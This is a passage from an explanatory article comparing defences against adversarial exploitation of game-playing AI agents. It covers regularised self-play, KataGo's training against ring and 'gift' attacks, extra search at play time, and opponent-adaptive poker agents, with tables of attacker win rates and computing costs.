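Rudolph and colleagues still warn that naive self-play can produce policies that are as exploitable as possible. Their three best methods all used an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its play, and their starting settings made this bonus larger than is usual when an agent learns alone. The bonus has much the same effect as a penalty for moving away from random play.

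OpenAI Five already used a mild form of this remedy, an entropy bonus that Berner and colleagues lowered as training went on. They compared several values of the bonus by how fast the agent's TrueSkill rating rose early in training, and their standard value did best. But the value that raises the rating fastest may not be the one that makes the agent hardest to exploit.

Regularisation takes little compute because it needs no extra opponents. The penalty for moving away from the current policy does require an extra pass through the network for each small batch of data, so Straka and colleagues left it out of the Generals.io agent's training. Training remained stable without it.

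The main doubt is whether the results carry over to larger games. Four of the five games resemble one another, and Rudolph and colleagues don't expect the same ranking of methods everywhere. There is some theoretical support. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives the first proof that a method of this general kind approaches a regularised equilibrium through self-play in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that some policy produced during training comes close to the equilibrium, but it may not be the last one. A policy at a regularised equilibrium also still makes the kind of mistakes described above.

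### Training Go programs on known attacks

Go is a good game for testing defences because the ring attack is well understood. A human novice can learn to stop it by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues examined three defences and trained new attackers against each.

Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small share of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more kinds of ring. KataGo learned to defend very well against the original attacker.

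For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a copy of KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go.

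The third defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. If these networks evaluate large groups by local rules, that might explain their errors on rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

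New attackers beat all three. The last column of the table gives the computing power used to train the attacker as a share of that used to train the defended program.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
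| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from outside the arms race | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Most of these attackers still build a ring, but they change its size, its position or the stones inside it, and KataGo does not recognise the new version as the same problem. The researchers think that the network does not represent rings in general, even after training on many examples.

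In the gift attack, KataGo gives its opponent two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. The network's input marks such forbidden moves, so it includes the information needed to avoid the mistake.

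The arms race helped KataGo against attacks it had already met. In each round, it soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just practised against, and it kept its defences against earlier attackers. But the race raised the total computing used for KataGo by about 31%, and finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. KataGo also became weaker at normal play. With 4,096 visits each, the network from before the race won 66% of its games against the one from after it.

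The attacker used against the vision transformer took far more computing in total than its victim, mainly because it started from the original KataGo attacker, which had itself taken a lot of computing to train. Adapting that attacker to the new program took about 409 days on a single GPU, compared with 563 for training the program itself. Without any adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the new program. The result shows that a different kind of network does not remove the weakness, but it doesn't show that such a network can be attacked from scratch with little computing.

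Training on attacks might still work despite these results. Stopping any one fixed attack took little compute, so training on a large enough collection might eventually cover them all. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks faster, or using methods such as PSRO and DeepNash's, with which an agent might discover the rings during training. The newest version of KataGo they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well later versions resist attack.

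### Searching for longer during play

An agent can sometimes correct its network's mistakes by looking further ahead. The extra search happens during the game, so it works with any trained network. In Go, more search consistently lowered the attackers' win rates:

| KataGo version | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, ring attack | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024, larger ring | 75% | 56% |
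| After nine rounds, final attacker | 59% | 42% |

Search was even more effective against the attacker from outside the arms race, whose win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The original attack still won most of its games against a KataGo that had not trained on ring positions, even at 10 million visits. Search may therefore help more once the network has learned something about rings, although the tests used different attackers.

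Unlike training, search requires extra computation on every move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits per move. At 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as many, the attacker with the larger ring still wins more than half the games.

Search is harder in games with hidden information, because the program can't determine the exact position. Sokota and colleagues trained a second network for Ataraxos that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program uses this network to generate many possible arrangements, plays out its options in each, and estimates which options do best. It then applies one more learning step to its policy, for that decision only, and picks its move from the updated policy.

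The second network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so its guesses may be wrong if an opponent arranges pieces in a way Ataraxos never would. Searching through more of these guesses won't necessarily help. Niemeijer and the Barrage champions could have tried such arrangements, but the match results don't show whether they did, or how much of the program's success came from search.

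### Adapting to the opponent

An agent that remembers earlier games could stop the same trick from working twice. *AlphaExploitem* describes a poker agent with such a memory, though its purpose is to win more from weak players. The agent's network is fixed after training, but it receives a record of every completed hand against the current opponent. It trained against highly rated earlier versions of itself, a wider selection of past versions, and hand-written players with typical faults such as too much aggression.

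The memory helped the agent win more. In Leduc poker, the agent won about 1.0 big blinds per hand from the hand-written players, compared with 0.5 for an agent that had neither the memory nor the flawed training opponents. It did about as well against weak players it had never met. Hiding the earlier hands from the agent cut its winnings by about half. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, it won about 0.38 per hand from familiar weak players, while the comparison agent won almost nothing.

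The paper also reports that the agent did not become worse against equilibrium players. This suggests that its normal play did not suffer, but it can't show that the agent is hard to exploit, because an equilibrium player does not try to punish mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always throws rock still breaks even on average against an opponent who plays each move equally often at random.

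To see what adaptation risks, take the player who throws rock 40% of the time and the other two options 30% each. An agent that throws paper with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise mixes evenly wins $0.1\lambda$ points a game. If the opponent switches to constant scissors, the agent loses $\lambda$ points a game instead. With a probability $c$ that the opponent has switched, the agent's expected score is

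$$\lambda\left[0.1(1-c) - c\right],$$

which is positive only if $c$ is below about 9%. Changing $\lambda$ makes the gamble larger or smaller, but it never improves the odds.

An opponent could also play badly for small stakes until the agent adapts, then exploit that adjustment in a large pot. AlphaExploitem's hand-written training opponents could not do this, because they never changed strategy. The saved versions of the agent it trained against could respond to earlier hands, which gave it some practice against opponents that adapt. Testing the agent against an attacker trained to mislead it would show whether that practice is enough.

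Tseng and colleagues suggest another kind of adaptation for Go, in which the defended program keeps learning while attackers look for weaknesses. This would take away one of the attacker's main advantages, a victim that does not change. They did not test the idea, and the program would have to learn from far fewer games than the attacker can play in private.

### Comparing the defences

The defences have faced very different tests:

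| Change | Toughest opponents in the tests | New attackers trained afterwards? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past opponents (OpenAI Five) | Professionals and 3,193 public teams | No, people looked for weaknesses by hand | A fifth of training games |
| PSRO | Exact best responses in five small games | Not needed, since the calculation covers every attacker | A full round of training for each new opponent |
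| League training | Trained exploiters in fighting games | Yes, and they won | Training the league's own exploiters |
| Regularised learning | Exact best responses in the same five games | Not needed, for the same reason | Very little |
| Regularised learning and search (Ataraxos) | Stratego champions | None in the main article | A few thousand dollars for all training |
| Ring positions in KataGo's training | Trained attackers | Yes, and they won | Less than 1% of training games |
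| Nine-round arms race | Trained attackers | Yes, and they won | About 31% more computing, and weaker normal play |
| Vision transformer | Trained attackers | Yes, and they won | A new program, trained from scratch |

Regularised learning has the best combination of evidence and cost. It gave the lowest exploitability in the only tests that covered every possible attacker, and it scaled up to Stratego for a few thousand dollars. But those tests used small games, and the Stratego matches were against humans.

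The Go defences look much worse, partly because they faced much harder tests. If Tseng and colleagues had tried only the original attack, they could have reported that KataGo's training on ring positions was a complete success. Ataraxos might also lose to a trained attacker, or it might be far more robust than KataGo. A good first test would be to train an attacker with about a tenth of the computing used to train Ataraxos, since that fraction was enough to beat KataGo in May 2024.
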